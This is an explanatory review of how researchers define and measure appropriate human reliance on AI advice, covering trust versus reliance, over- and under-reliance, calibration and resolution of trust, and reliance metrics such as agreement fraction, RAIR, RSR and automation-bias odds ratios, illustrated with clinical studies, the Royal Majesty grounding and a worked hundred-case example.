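# Appropriate reliance on AI: how it is defined and measured

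## What trust and reliance are, and how each can go wrong

Appropriate reliance on AI means following an AI system's advice as much as one should, and in the right cases. Researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) first studied the problem with autopilots and factory controllers. Researchers in human-computer interaction now study it with diagnostic software, decision aids and chatbots. Researchers in both fields broadly agree that people go wrong by following advice too readily, too rarely, or in the wrong cases, but they disagree about which pattern of reliance is appropriate, and therefore about how to measure it.

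In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short fictional patient cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. The researchers deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, rated how much they trusted it, and then learned whether it was correct. They gained ten points for accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, and lost ten otherwise.

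They accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748) and rejected about one in six of the correct ones (112 of 680). The rejections include 26 decisions on which time ran out; without those, the rejection rate drops to 13%. Either way, the same group relied on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others. Training that only raised their trust in AI would probably have led them to reject fewer correct recommendations but accept more wrong ones. The sample was small and the AI was wrong more often than right, an error rate no hospital would tolerate, so the percentages should not be generalized far beyond this study.

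### Trust as an attitude, reliance as a behaviour

Definitions of trust usually start from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on automation. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Someone who can check every output without effort, or who has nothing to lose, doesn't need trust. Laboratory researchers therefore have to give participants something to lose, so in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), participants earned an extra £0.10 for every correct decision.

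Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or advice. Some well-known definitions of trust blur the distinction between the two. The most widely used definition in organisational research, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Other writers define trust as the risky behaviour itself. Lee and See separate these using a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude. A radiologist, for example, might believe that a program has missed few tumours, come to trust it, intend to follow it, and then sign off on its reading. If trust meant reliance, a researcher who saw people rely more on a system during a busy shift would record a rise in trust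 when only the workload had changed.

People fairly often trust automation without relying on it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't, because they lack the time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also matters, since people can trust a system but trust themselves more. He and colleagues gave 249 people logic questions with AI advice and asked them to estimate their own scores. When the AI disagreed with them, people who overestimated their scores switched to its answer 32% of the time, compared with 53% for those who estimated accurately. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the scores counted answers given after the advice. Rejecting good advice therefore lowered a person's score and made them more likely to be classed as overestimating.

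People also sometimes rely on AI without trusting it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists influences on reliance other than trust, including saving time, reducing workload, avoiding a risk and being curious about what the system can do. The clinicians in the opening example may have relied on AI in this way. On a seven-point scale, they rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones, before being told which were wrong. They accepted 84% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. Trust and behaviour moved in the same direction, but clinicians often accepted recommendations despite rating them lower. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that participants may have found some wrong advice plausible, hard to check or a welcome saving of effort, but they did not test these explanations.

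### Misuse, disuse and abuse

The classic terms for these failures come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). *Use* is when operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, and *disuse* is neglecting or underusing it. *Abuse* is when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result.

Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground with 1,509 people aboard on a voyage from Bermuda to Boston in June 1995. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed, and the autopilot stopped correcting for wind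 and current. Codes on the receiver's display indicated the change, but no officer noticed them.

Two of the safeguards on the bridge depended on the receiver that had failed. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the faulty receiver, so the chart always agreed with the electronic map. An alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's dead reckoning, but it never sounded because both used the same heading and speed data. The depth alarm did not depend on the receiver, but it was still at its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3, which made it useless. On the second evening the chief officer mistook a radar target for the buoy he was expecting. The officer who relieved him did nothing when lookouts reported red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. The ship ran aground near Nantucket at 22:25 on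 10 June, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was and some 33 hours after the cable failed (Lee and See say 24). Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB estimated the cost at about $7 million.

The officers had reason to trust the receiver, which had worked well for three and a half years. The NTSB concluded that they may therefore have seen no need to check its position against a second source. A separate radio-navigation set on the same bridge gave the correct position at the site of the grounding.

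The NTSB blamed over-reliance, but also the company's failure to train its officers and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line, the autopilot's manufacturer offered classroom and simulator training, but the owner bought none of it. This comes close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse, which they say can promote misuse.

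Lee and See illustrate disuse with Shoshana Zuboff's field research of the 1980s, which found paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Disuse rarely causes accidents as conspicuous as a shipwreck, so it is easier to overlook, but experiments can reveal it. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of diagnosis in Barrett's esophagus (a change in the lining of the gullet that can precede cancer), examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

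Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, often because designers forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour of operation out of a thousand, and a detector catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 1% of normal hours. Over a thousand hours, it will give about one true alarm and ten false ones. An operator who starts to ignore the detector has correctly learned that most of its alarms are false, but may miss the one in eleven that signals a real fault.

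### Which terms name attitudes, behaviours and causes

Writers often use the words for these failures interchangeably, although the words name different kinds of thing.

| Term | What it names | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-trust, under-trust | An attitude of the user | Trust above, or below, what the system's capability warrants |
| Over-reliance (misuse), under-reliance (disuse) | A behaviour of the user | Following advice more, or less, than one should |
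| Abuse | A behaviour of designers and managers | Automating a task without due regard for the people who work with it |
| Automation bias | A cause of over-reliance | The tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard contrary information |
| Complacency | A cause of over-reliance | Lax monitoring of a system that usually works |

Over-trust can lead to over-reliance, but either can occur without the other, for the same reasons that people can trust a system without relying on it or rely on it without trusting it. Lee and See use "distrust" for the under-trust described in the table.

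The last two rows are less settled. Ibrahim and colleagues treat automation bias and complacency as mechanisms behind over-reliance. Parasuraman and Riley reverse the order, so that over-reliance can result in failures of monitoring and in biased decisions. Both descriptions fit what happened on the bridge of the *Royal Majesty*. Officers who had stopped checking were already relying too much, and a convincing map display then inclined them to disregard signs that the ship was off course. Ibrahim and colleagues' later usage is more convenient because "over-reliance" can then name the act.

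Automation bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

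Complacency is harder to define, partly because researchers have also measured it as an attitude. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4% of automation failures, while the others detected 18.7%. If the questionnaire had measured lax monitoring, the high scorers should have detected fewer failures, so a trusting disposition is evidently different from a failure to watch the instruments.

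### Measuring how much people rely

Experimenters mostly use one of two designs. In a *two-step design*, people answer alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. In a *one-step design*, they see the task and the advice together and answer once. Choudhury and colleagues used the one-step design, so they cannot tell clinicians who followed the AI from those who would have reached the same conclusion without it.

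The two-step design records a person's answer before they see the AI's advice, but that answer can later change for reasons unrelated to the advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear specialists and trainees diagnose 100 images alone, then again three months later with AI predictions. In the second reading, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. But in 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's first, correct answer, so its advice is unlikely to explain the change. Yi and colleagues attribute these reversals to ordinary variation between readings.

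A shorter gap reduces that noise, but asking people to commit to an answer before they see advice still changes how they treat the advice. According to He and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues used this requirement as one of several ways to reduce over-reliance, with some success. Two-step experiments may therefore understate how readily people follow advice shown from the start.

There are three simple measures of how much people rely on AI. The first two, used by He and colleagues, suit choices between fixed options. The third comes from research on advice-taking and suits numerical estimates.

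**Agreement fraction** = final decisions that match the AI's advice ÷ all decisions

**Switch fraction** = decisions in which the person switched to the AI's answer ÷ decisions in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's

**Weight of advice** = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If someone values a house at £200,000, sees an AI estimate of £240,000 and settles on £230,000, the weight of advice is 30,000 ÷ 40,000, or 0.75. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it entirely. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. A one-step design yields only the agreement fraction, because the other two measures require a first answer, which that design doesn't collect.

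None of the three formulas contains a term for who was right, so none can show whether the reliance was appropriate. In a study by He and colleagues, the AI gave correct advice in 66.7% of cases, and participants' final decisions matched its advice in 66.5%. Although these rates were almost equal, participants were right in only 56.9% of their decisions, well below the AI alone. These averages imply that they followed wrong advice in at least 9.6% of decisions and went against correct advice in at least 9.8%.

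The switch fraction has the same limitation. The clinicians in Yi and colleagues' study switched to the AI's answer in 395 of 499 disagreements, or 79%. This worked well because the AI was right on 95% of the images, and if anything they could have switched more often. Switching that often would have been a poor policy with the AI in the opening example, which was right in 10 of 21 cases.

### One hundred cases

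In this invented example, a user makes one hundred yes-or-no decisions in a two-step design. Seventy of the cases are typical and thirty are unusual.

| Invented example | Both right | Both wrong | Only the AI right | Only the user right | Total | User right alone | AI right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical cases | 47 | 5 | 16 | 2 | 70 | 49 | 63 |
| Unusual cases | 13 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 30 | 21 | 17 |
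| All cases | 60 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 70 | 80 |
| User switches to the AI's answer | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 16 | | |

Out of 100 cases, the user alone is right in 70 and the AI in 80, though she does better than the AI on the unusual cases. They agree in 70 cases, and she keeps her answer in all of them, including the ten where both are wrong. They disagree in the other 30, and she switches to the AI's answer in 16: 12 of the 20 where only the AI is right, and 4 of the 10 where only she is right. Her final answer therefore matches the AI's in 70 + 16 = 86 cases, so her agreement fraction is 86 out of 100. Her switch fraction is 16 out of 30, or 53%.

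Users with these same two scores can finish with different numbers of correct answers. The user in the table finishes with 78. A user who made all 16 switches in cases where only the AI was right would finish with 86. Another, who switched in all ten cases where only she had been right and in six where only the AI was right, would finish with 66.

Researchers have proposed five accounts of what she should have done. Under the oldest, her trust should match the AI's capability, and should differ between the typical and the unusual cases if that capability does. The second grades each decision by whether the AI turned out to be right, so her 12 switches out of 20 and her 4 out of 10 feed into separate scores. The third uses signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, to separate her ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice from her general readiness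 to accept advice. The fourth, from decision theory, compares her results with the best expected score someone could get by using all the available information correctly. The fifth tests whether she and the AI together do better than either would alone.

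## Trust that matches what the system can do

The oldest account, from Bonnie Muir's 1987 paper on the design of decision aids, starts from the user's state of mind. Muir argued that designers can bring people's trust into line with what a machine merits. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, summarise her advice in four steps: make the machine's trustworthiness easier to perceive, let users adjust the criteria they use to judge it, help them decide which tasks to hand over, and correct whichever part of their trust is miscalibrated. Lee and See developed this into a full account, in which misuse and disuse depend partly on how well trust matches the automation's true capabilities.

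Someone reading an AI's recommendation usually can't tell whether it is right, or they wouldn't need it. How much they check is guided by how well they expect the system to perform, based on experience, training and reputation. Users who expect too much skip checks they needed to make (misuse), while those who expect too little redo work the system had already done well (disuse). A mismatch between trust and capability can therefore explain both errors.

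Errors in trust can also sustain themselves. Lee and See describe a loop in which an operator who distrusts a controller leaves it switched off and never sees it work, so they have no reason to change their mind. An operator who trusts it a lot watches it less closely, and their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. A small difference in initial trust can leave one person fully reliant on the automation and another working entirely by hand.

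Designers cannot know in advance which outputs will be wrong, but they can influence what users expect. Lee and See recommend that they "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust", for example by showing how well the system has performed in different situations. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can judge it more accurately.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

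Lee and See draw a graph with the automation's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis. Trust equals capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the diagonal (over-trust), and falls short of it below the diagonal (under-trust). *Calibration* is how closely a person's trust corresponds to the system's capability, so a well-calibrated person's trust lies on or near the diagonal.

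*Resolution* is how strongly trust changes when capability changes. Suppose one program is right 95% of the time and another 60%, and a user expects 80% from the first and 75% from the second. The user has noticed which is better but has greatly underestimated the difference. Resolution is low when, as here, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Lee and See take this idea from Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman's 1998 work on trust in decision aids. Cohen later applied it to training for a helicopter pilots' aid. The lesson was that trust becomes more appropriate when people distinguish precisely between situations. *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* (de Visser, Cohen, Parasuraman and colleagues, 2014) describes how to design visual cues that bring a system's perceived trustworthiness closer to its actual trustworthiness.

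*Functional specificity* is the degree to which someone trusts particular functions separately, rather than the system as a whole. A lawyer with high functional specificity might trust a chatbot to summarise a contract but not to cite cases. Lee and See report experiments in which a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. An operator who loses trust in the whole system after one fault will also stop using the parts that still work.

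*Temporal specificity* is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had trust that fitted their receiver's record over three and a half years, but didn't fit its condition after the antenna cable came loose. Lee and See describe the delay with a first-order differential equation, which means that trust approaches its new level exponentially. In the simplest version, where trust eventually reaches the new capability:

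**T(t) = C + (T₀ − C) × e^(−t/k)**

Here T₀ is the person's trust when capability changes, C is the new capability, t is the time since the change, and k is the *time constant*. A smaller k means higher temporal specificity. If k is ten hours and trust is at 90% when capability falls to 50%, trust will still be about 65% after ten hours. According to Lee and See, a time-series equation of this general kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance in one set of experiments.

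A single time constant is probably too simple, because good and bad experiences don't affect trust equally. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people viewed a series of images and then, in each of 40 trials, tried to pick out one they had seen. Each trial followed the two-step design, with advice from an automated aid. The aid's failures changed their trust more than its successes did.

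It can be reasonable for trust to fall more after a failure than it rises after a success. Suppose someone expects an aid to be right 80% of the time, and moves her estimate a tenth of the way towards 100% after a success or towards 0% after a failure. A success raises the estimate to 82%, while a failure lowers it to 72%. If the aid really is right 80% of the time, these changes balance out on average. Trust would settle too low only if failures had an even larger effect than this. Lee and See do report that trust tends to follow a system's worst behaviour, and that early unreliability keeps trust low even after the system improves.

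### Measuring the gap and the slope

Two simple measures turn calibration and resolution into numbers, provided that trust and capability are on the same scale.

**Gap** = trust − capability

**Slope** = change in trust ÷ change in capability

A positive gap means over-trust and a negative gap means under-trust. Nobody's trust will match capability exactly, so researchers may also set a tolerance within which they count trust as calibrated. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) does this in a prototype chatbot. It estimates human trust and machine trustworthiness on scales from 0 to 1, and sets tolerances of 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring.

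A slope of 1 means trust changes as much as capability does, and a slope of 0 means trust doesn't change with capability. With more than two levels of capability, a researcher can fit a straight line and take its slope. An experiment that tests only one level can measure the gap but not the slope.

In the hundred-case example, the AI is right in 90% of typical cases and 57% of unusual ones. Suppose the user estimates 83% and 73%. She under-trusts the AI by 7 points in typical cases and over-trusts it by 16 in unusual ones. Weighted by the number of cases, these errors cancel out: her estimates average 80%, which matches the AI's overall accuracy, so her overall gap is zero. But her trust changes by only 10 points between the two types of case, while the AI's accuracy changes by 33, a slope of 0.3. Whether she counts as under-trusting the AI in typical cases also depends on the tolerance,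 since a gap of −0.07 is under-trust at a tolerance of 0.06 but calibrated at 0.08.

To see whether this affects her decisions, suppose she knows that she is right in 70% of cases of either kind, and always follows her own judgment or the system's, whichever she expects to be more accurate. The table compares her with three other users who do the same.

| Estimates of the AI's accuracy (typical / unusual) | Overall gap | Slope | Correct final answers out of 100 |
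| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 83% / 73% (the user in the example) | 0 | 0.3 | 80 |
| 80% / 80% | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| 80% / 47% | −10 points | 1 | 84 |
| 90% / 57% | 0 | 1 | 84 |

The user in the example would follow the AI everywhere, because 83% and 73% are both above 70%. The user who underestimates the AI by 10 points would follow it in typical cases and rely on herself in unusual ones, and would get four more answers right. Good resolution helps more here than a perfect average, but it doesn't always. If that user's estimates were another 15 points lower, she would never follow the AI and would get 70 answers right.

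### The same words in forecasting

Weather forecasters use similar terms, but not in quite the same way. They often grade probability forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between each forecast and what happened, where 1 means that the event occurred and 0 that it didn't. Lower scores are better. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three parts:

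**Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty**

Miscalibration is the average squared difference between a forecast and how often the event occurred when the forecaster gave that forecast. Murphy called this term "reliability", although a higher value is worse. Resolution is the average squared difference between those frequencies and the event's overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is.

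If we treat the user's estimates as forecasts that the AI will be right, her score is 0.011 − 0.023 + 0.160 = 0.148. Someone who said 80% every time would score 0.160, and someone who knew the exact accuracy for each kind of case would score 0.137. By this measure, she has gained about half of what she could from distinguishing the two kinds of case.

Her resolution of 0.023 is the highest possible for these two groups, because Murphy's term measures only whether she gives different estimates to cases with different frequencies. It would stay the same if she swapped her two estimates and trusted the AI more in unusual cases. Her estimates are too close together, which is miscalibration under Murphy's formula but poor resolution in Lee and See's terms, under which her overall calibration is perfect. A claim that someone's trust is "calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether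 the trust is calibrated on average or for each kind of case.

### Whether trust and capability share a scale

Trust is easy to measure in the example because the user states it as a percentage. Researchers more often use questionnaires, and there is no obvious way to convert agreement with "I can trust this system" into a percentage of correct answers.

Ding and colleagues ran into this problem before participants had used their chatbot. They set its starting trustworthiness at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They measured each participant's starting trust with a seven-point questionnaire, rescaled so that 1 became 0 and 7 became 1. Starting trust ranged from 0.540 to 0.746, so all 15 participants began in "under-trust". Yet their average answer on their intention to trust the chatbot was about 5 out of 7, which is fairly positive.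 To count as calibrated on the hiring tasks, a participant would have needed an average answer of about 6.1.

The prototype's standard message for under-trust told users that the system generally performed well and that they could rely on it. A designer who used the same starting values in a real product might encourage reliance in people whose caution was justified. The tolerances also failed to work as intended. Ding and colleagues set the strictest one for legal tasks, where they wanted the quickest response, but gaps exceeded the tolerance in only 64% of legal steps, compared with 82% of financial and 69% of hiring steps, because the gaps in the legal sessions were smaller. With five participants per scenario, these percentages describe the prototype and don't show how people in general trust chatbots.

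Beltrão and colleagues label trust without measuring the system's capability. They showed people short videos about facial recognition, either for policing (711 people) or for payments (227 people), then asked them to complete a trust questionnaire scored from 1 to 5 and to describe their trust in words. From the answers, they classed scores of 2.30 or below as under-trust, 2.31 to 3.60 as adequate trust, and 3.61 or above as over-trust. The top range corresponds roughly to people who said they trusted the system completely.

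A score of 3.8 would therefore suggest over-trust whether the system misidentified one face in ten or one in a million. Beltrão and colleagues present the ranges as a first guide for interpretation, and ask researchers to consider the context. A questionnaire can reasonably be used this way, but it can't establish that trust is too high. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) point out that calibrated trust requires distinguishing how trustworthy a system is from how trustworthy users perceive it to be. Beltrão and colleagues also describe over-trust and under-trust as "poor resolution", although in Lee and See's terms these are failures of calibration.

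Defenders of the account have two replies. One is to ask people for a percentage, as in the example, which puts trust and accuracy on a common scale. But a percentage expresses a belief about performance, and Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that rests on beliefs. Someone may believe that a surgical robot succeeds 99% of the time and still feel uneasy about relying on it. Researchers who take the definition of trust as an attitude seriously would want to measure that unease, while others might treat it as measurement error.

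The other reply is to measure only changes in trust and capability, not the gap between them. If a system improves and a person's questionnaire score doesn't, their trust hasn't risen with the system's capability, whatever the scale. Researchers can also compare two interfaces by asking which produces the larger change in trust for the same change in capability. This approach doesn't need a common zero point, but the slope no longer has an ideal value of 1. It also assumes that the questionnaire registers real changes in trust. In Ding and colleagues' logs, estimated human trust stayed the same after 16 of 25 deliberate degradations of the chatbot, and it's impossible to tell from the logs whether participants noticed the problem but their reaction went unmeasured.

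### Which capability trust should match

Even on a common scale, a system has no single level of capability. The AI in the example is right in 80% of cases because 70% of them are typical. If the user moved to an office where half the cases were unusual, the AI's accuracy would fall to 73%. Her estimates of its accuracy on each kind of case would average 78%, so she would over-trust it by about 5 points, although neither she nor the AI had changed.

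Whether trust matches a system's ability depends as much on the standard of success as on the choice of cases. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly on a single try, but only 85% when it must also be right on repeated tries and on reworded versions of the same question. Someone who expects it to get 90% right would under-trust it by 5 points on the first standard and over-trust it by 5 points on the second.

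The percentage of correct outputs is also not always the right standard. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced operators' trust more than a large but constant error, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand. This seems sensible, since a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is never right, but anyone who knows this can subtract two.

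Lee and See define trust as an attitude about whether a system will help a person achieve their goals, so trust should arguably match how well the system can serve those goals. A person asking a chatbot one question cares about a single answer, while a company using it to process thousands of similar invoices needs consistency. Someone who does both should have a separate level of trust for each, as functional specificity permits.

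This is a good reply, and Ding and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their prototype. They propose either deriving its starting value from performance on the kind of task at hand or making no judgement about calibration until there is enough evidence. But researchers still have to choose the cases and the standard, and unless they state both before they measure trust, they can find over-trust or under-trust in the same person by choosing a different benchmark.

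Measures of trust have two further limits as guides to reliance. First, knowing the AI's accuracy doesn't tell a user whether to follow it unless she also knows her own. An AI that is right 80% of the time gives someone who is right 70% of the time a reason to defer, but not someone who is right 90% of the time. Second, a user may not act on her estimates. The user in the example switched to the AI's answer in only 16 of the 30 disagreements, though her estimates would lead her to follow it in all 30. Gap and slope describe her estimates, so they would be the same if she had switched in a different 16 cases and finished with 66 correct answers instead of 78. Lee and See accept that trust influences reliance without determining it, but hold that trust still matters because the user takes it with her to the next hundred cases.

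The account also doesn't specify how finely to divide the cases. Among the 30 unusual cases, the AI is right in 17 and wrong in 13. If the user could recognise some feature that separated these two groups, her trust should differ between them, just as it should between typical and unusual cases. If the cases were divided finely enough, each group would contain a single case, in which the AI's accuracy is either 100% or 0%. Matching trust to capability would then mean accepting the AI's advice whenever it is right and rejecting it whenever it is wrong.

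## Judging each decision by whether the AI was right

Most experiments on AI advice apply that rule directly, without asking people about their trust. People who follow incorrect advice over-rely on the AI, and those who reject correct advice under-rely on it. The researcher needs only a record of what people did and a list of the right answers, and doesn't have to put trust and capability on the same scale. This is *outcome-graded reliance*, because it is measured against answers the participants don't have when they decide. The alternative is *strategy-graded reliance*, which depends on whether following the AI was a good bet given what the person knew.

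Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 peer-reviewed experiments and found three ways of measuring reliance by this rule. Ten used correctness-only rates, which are calculated from the advice and the final answer. Another ten used two rates, RAIR and RSR, which also use the answer people gave before they saw the advice. The other two classified the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental.

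The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table shows how each approach classifies each combination and how many decisions in the hundred-case example fall into it.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Correctness-only rates | RAIR and RSR | Beneficial and detrimental influence | Cases in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
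| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 4 |
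| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 6 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Left out | Beneficial reliance | 60 |

The labels fit yes-or-no tasks best. With three or more options, a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and give a different wrong answer. The correctness-only label for this case is over-reliance, even though the person didn't follow the AI.

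### Correctness-only rates

**Over-reliance rate** = wrong final answers when the advice was wrong ÷ all cases of wrong advice

**Under-reliance rate** = wrong final answers when the advice was right ÷ all cases of right advice

In the example, the AI is wrong in 20 cases, and the user's final answer is wrong in 14 of them, so her over-reliance rate is 70%. The AI is right in the other 80 cases, and her final answer is wrong in 8 of them, so her under-reliance rate is 10%. Judging by these figures, she seems to accept almost anything the AI suggests.

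But in ten of those 14 cases, she had already given the same wrong answer before she saw the advice. The AI led her away from a right answer only four times. If she had ignored the advice, she would still have made those ten errors and had an over-reliance rate of 50%.

*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem using an example in which an AI and a person are each right in ten of 20 cases. Suppose the task is yes-or-no and the person ignores the AI. If both are right in eight of the same cases, the person's under-reliance rate is 20% and their over-reliance rate is 80%. If both are right in only five of the same cases, both rates are 50%. The person ignores the advice each time, so the rates differ only because the person's errors overlap differently with the AI's. For this reason, *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues,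 2026) classes such rates as measures of agreement, which can't show whether the AI influenced anyone.

Correctness-only rates still work in a one-step design, such as Choudhury and colleagues' study of clinicians. A hospital also needs the 70% figure if it wants to know how many of an AI's errors get past its staff, whether or not the staff would have made the same errors on their own. The rate is misleading only as a measure of how the advice affected the user.

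### RAIR and RSR

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) require participants to answer before seeing the AI's advice, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether someone relied on the advice or already agreed with it. They also require this on ethical grounds, because it matters whether the AI's advice led someone into a mistake or the person couldn't have solved the case anyway.

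They then leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. If someone gives the same answer before and after advice that confirms it, nothing in their behaviour shows whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If both are wrong and the person then finds the right answer, Schemmer and colleagues regard this as collaboration, which matters for joint performance but isn't reliance. That leaves four combinations, from which they calculate two rates:

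**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases in which the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases in which the person kept their right answer ÷ cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong

In 20 cases, the user in the example was wrong at first and the AI was right. She switched to the AI's answer in 12 of them, so her RAIR is 60%. In another ten cases, she was right at first and the AI was wrong. She kept her answer in six of those, so her RSR is also 60%. The ten errors she shared with the AI no longer affect her score.

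Leaving out cases where the person and the AI already agreed is sometimes clearly sensible. In Yi and colleagues' study, correctness-only rates would count as under-reliance the 33 cases in which clinicians dropped a correct diagnosis that the AI shared. But agreement can also do harm, because advice that confirms a wrong answer may discourage someone from checking it. The user in the example might have caught some of the ten errors she shared with the AI if she had looked again. Neither RAIR nor RSR measures this effect.

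The two approaches also give the term "over-reliance" different meanings. Under the correctness-only approach, her over-reliance rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Under Schemmer and colleagues' approach, over-reliance means giving up a right answer for wrong advice, which she did in 4 cases out of 10, or 40%. Raees and Papangelis give another formula in their appendix, which divides those four cases by all 30 initial disagreements, for a rate of 13%. A published over-reliance rate therefore means little without its formula. (The same appendix misprints the formula for RSR, which as printed always equals 1.)

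A perfect user would score 100% on both RAIR and RSR, but Schemmer and colleagues expect this to remain a theoretical goal. They distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which don't. If all of an AI's errors were random, a person would do best to always follow an AI that was more accurate than them on average, and never follow one that was less accurate. They intend their measure for tasks where many errors are systematic. Real systems make both kinds of error, and each random error can lower a user's score even if nobody could have detected it.

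The threshold for appropriate reliance is less clear, and Schemmer and colleagues have defined it in two ways. In 2022 they called reliance appropriate if both rates were better than chance, which is 50% in a yes-or-no task. The user in the example passes this test, with 60% on each. In 2023 they called reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together did better than either alone. She fails this test because she finishes with 78 right answers, while the AI alone has 80.

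### Beneficial and detrimental influence

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, start from *technology dominance*, the power of an AI system to sway human judgment. They separate a negative component, automation bias, from a positive one, which they call *algorithm appreciation*. The person's first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, and they keep all eight combinations, including those where the person and the AI agree from the start.

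Some of the labels are confusing. "Beneficial over-reliance" means that the person switched to the AI's answer and was right to do so, but it sounds like a contradiction if over-reliance means following advice more than one should. Campagner and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, also call it "correct adherence", which is clearer.

They turn the combinations into ratios of odds, where the odds of a combination are the number of cases in which it occurs divided by the number in which it doesn't:

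**Automation bias** = odds of giving up a right answer for wrong advice ÷ odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice

**Self-anchoring bias** = odds of keeping a wrong answer against right advice ÷ odds of giving up a wrong answer for right advice

A value above 1 means the harmful response was more common than the helpful one. For the user in the example, automation bias is (4 ÷ 96) ÷ (6 ÷ 94), or 0.65, and self-anchoring bias is (8 ÷ 92) ÷ (12 ÷ 88), or 0.64. Both values are below 1, so she gives the helpful response more often than the harmful one to both kinds of advice.

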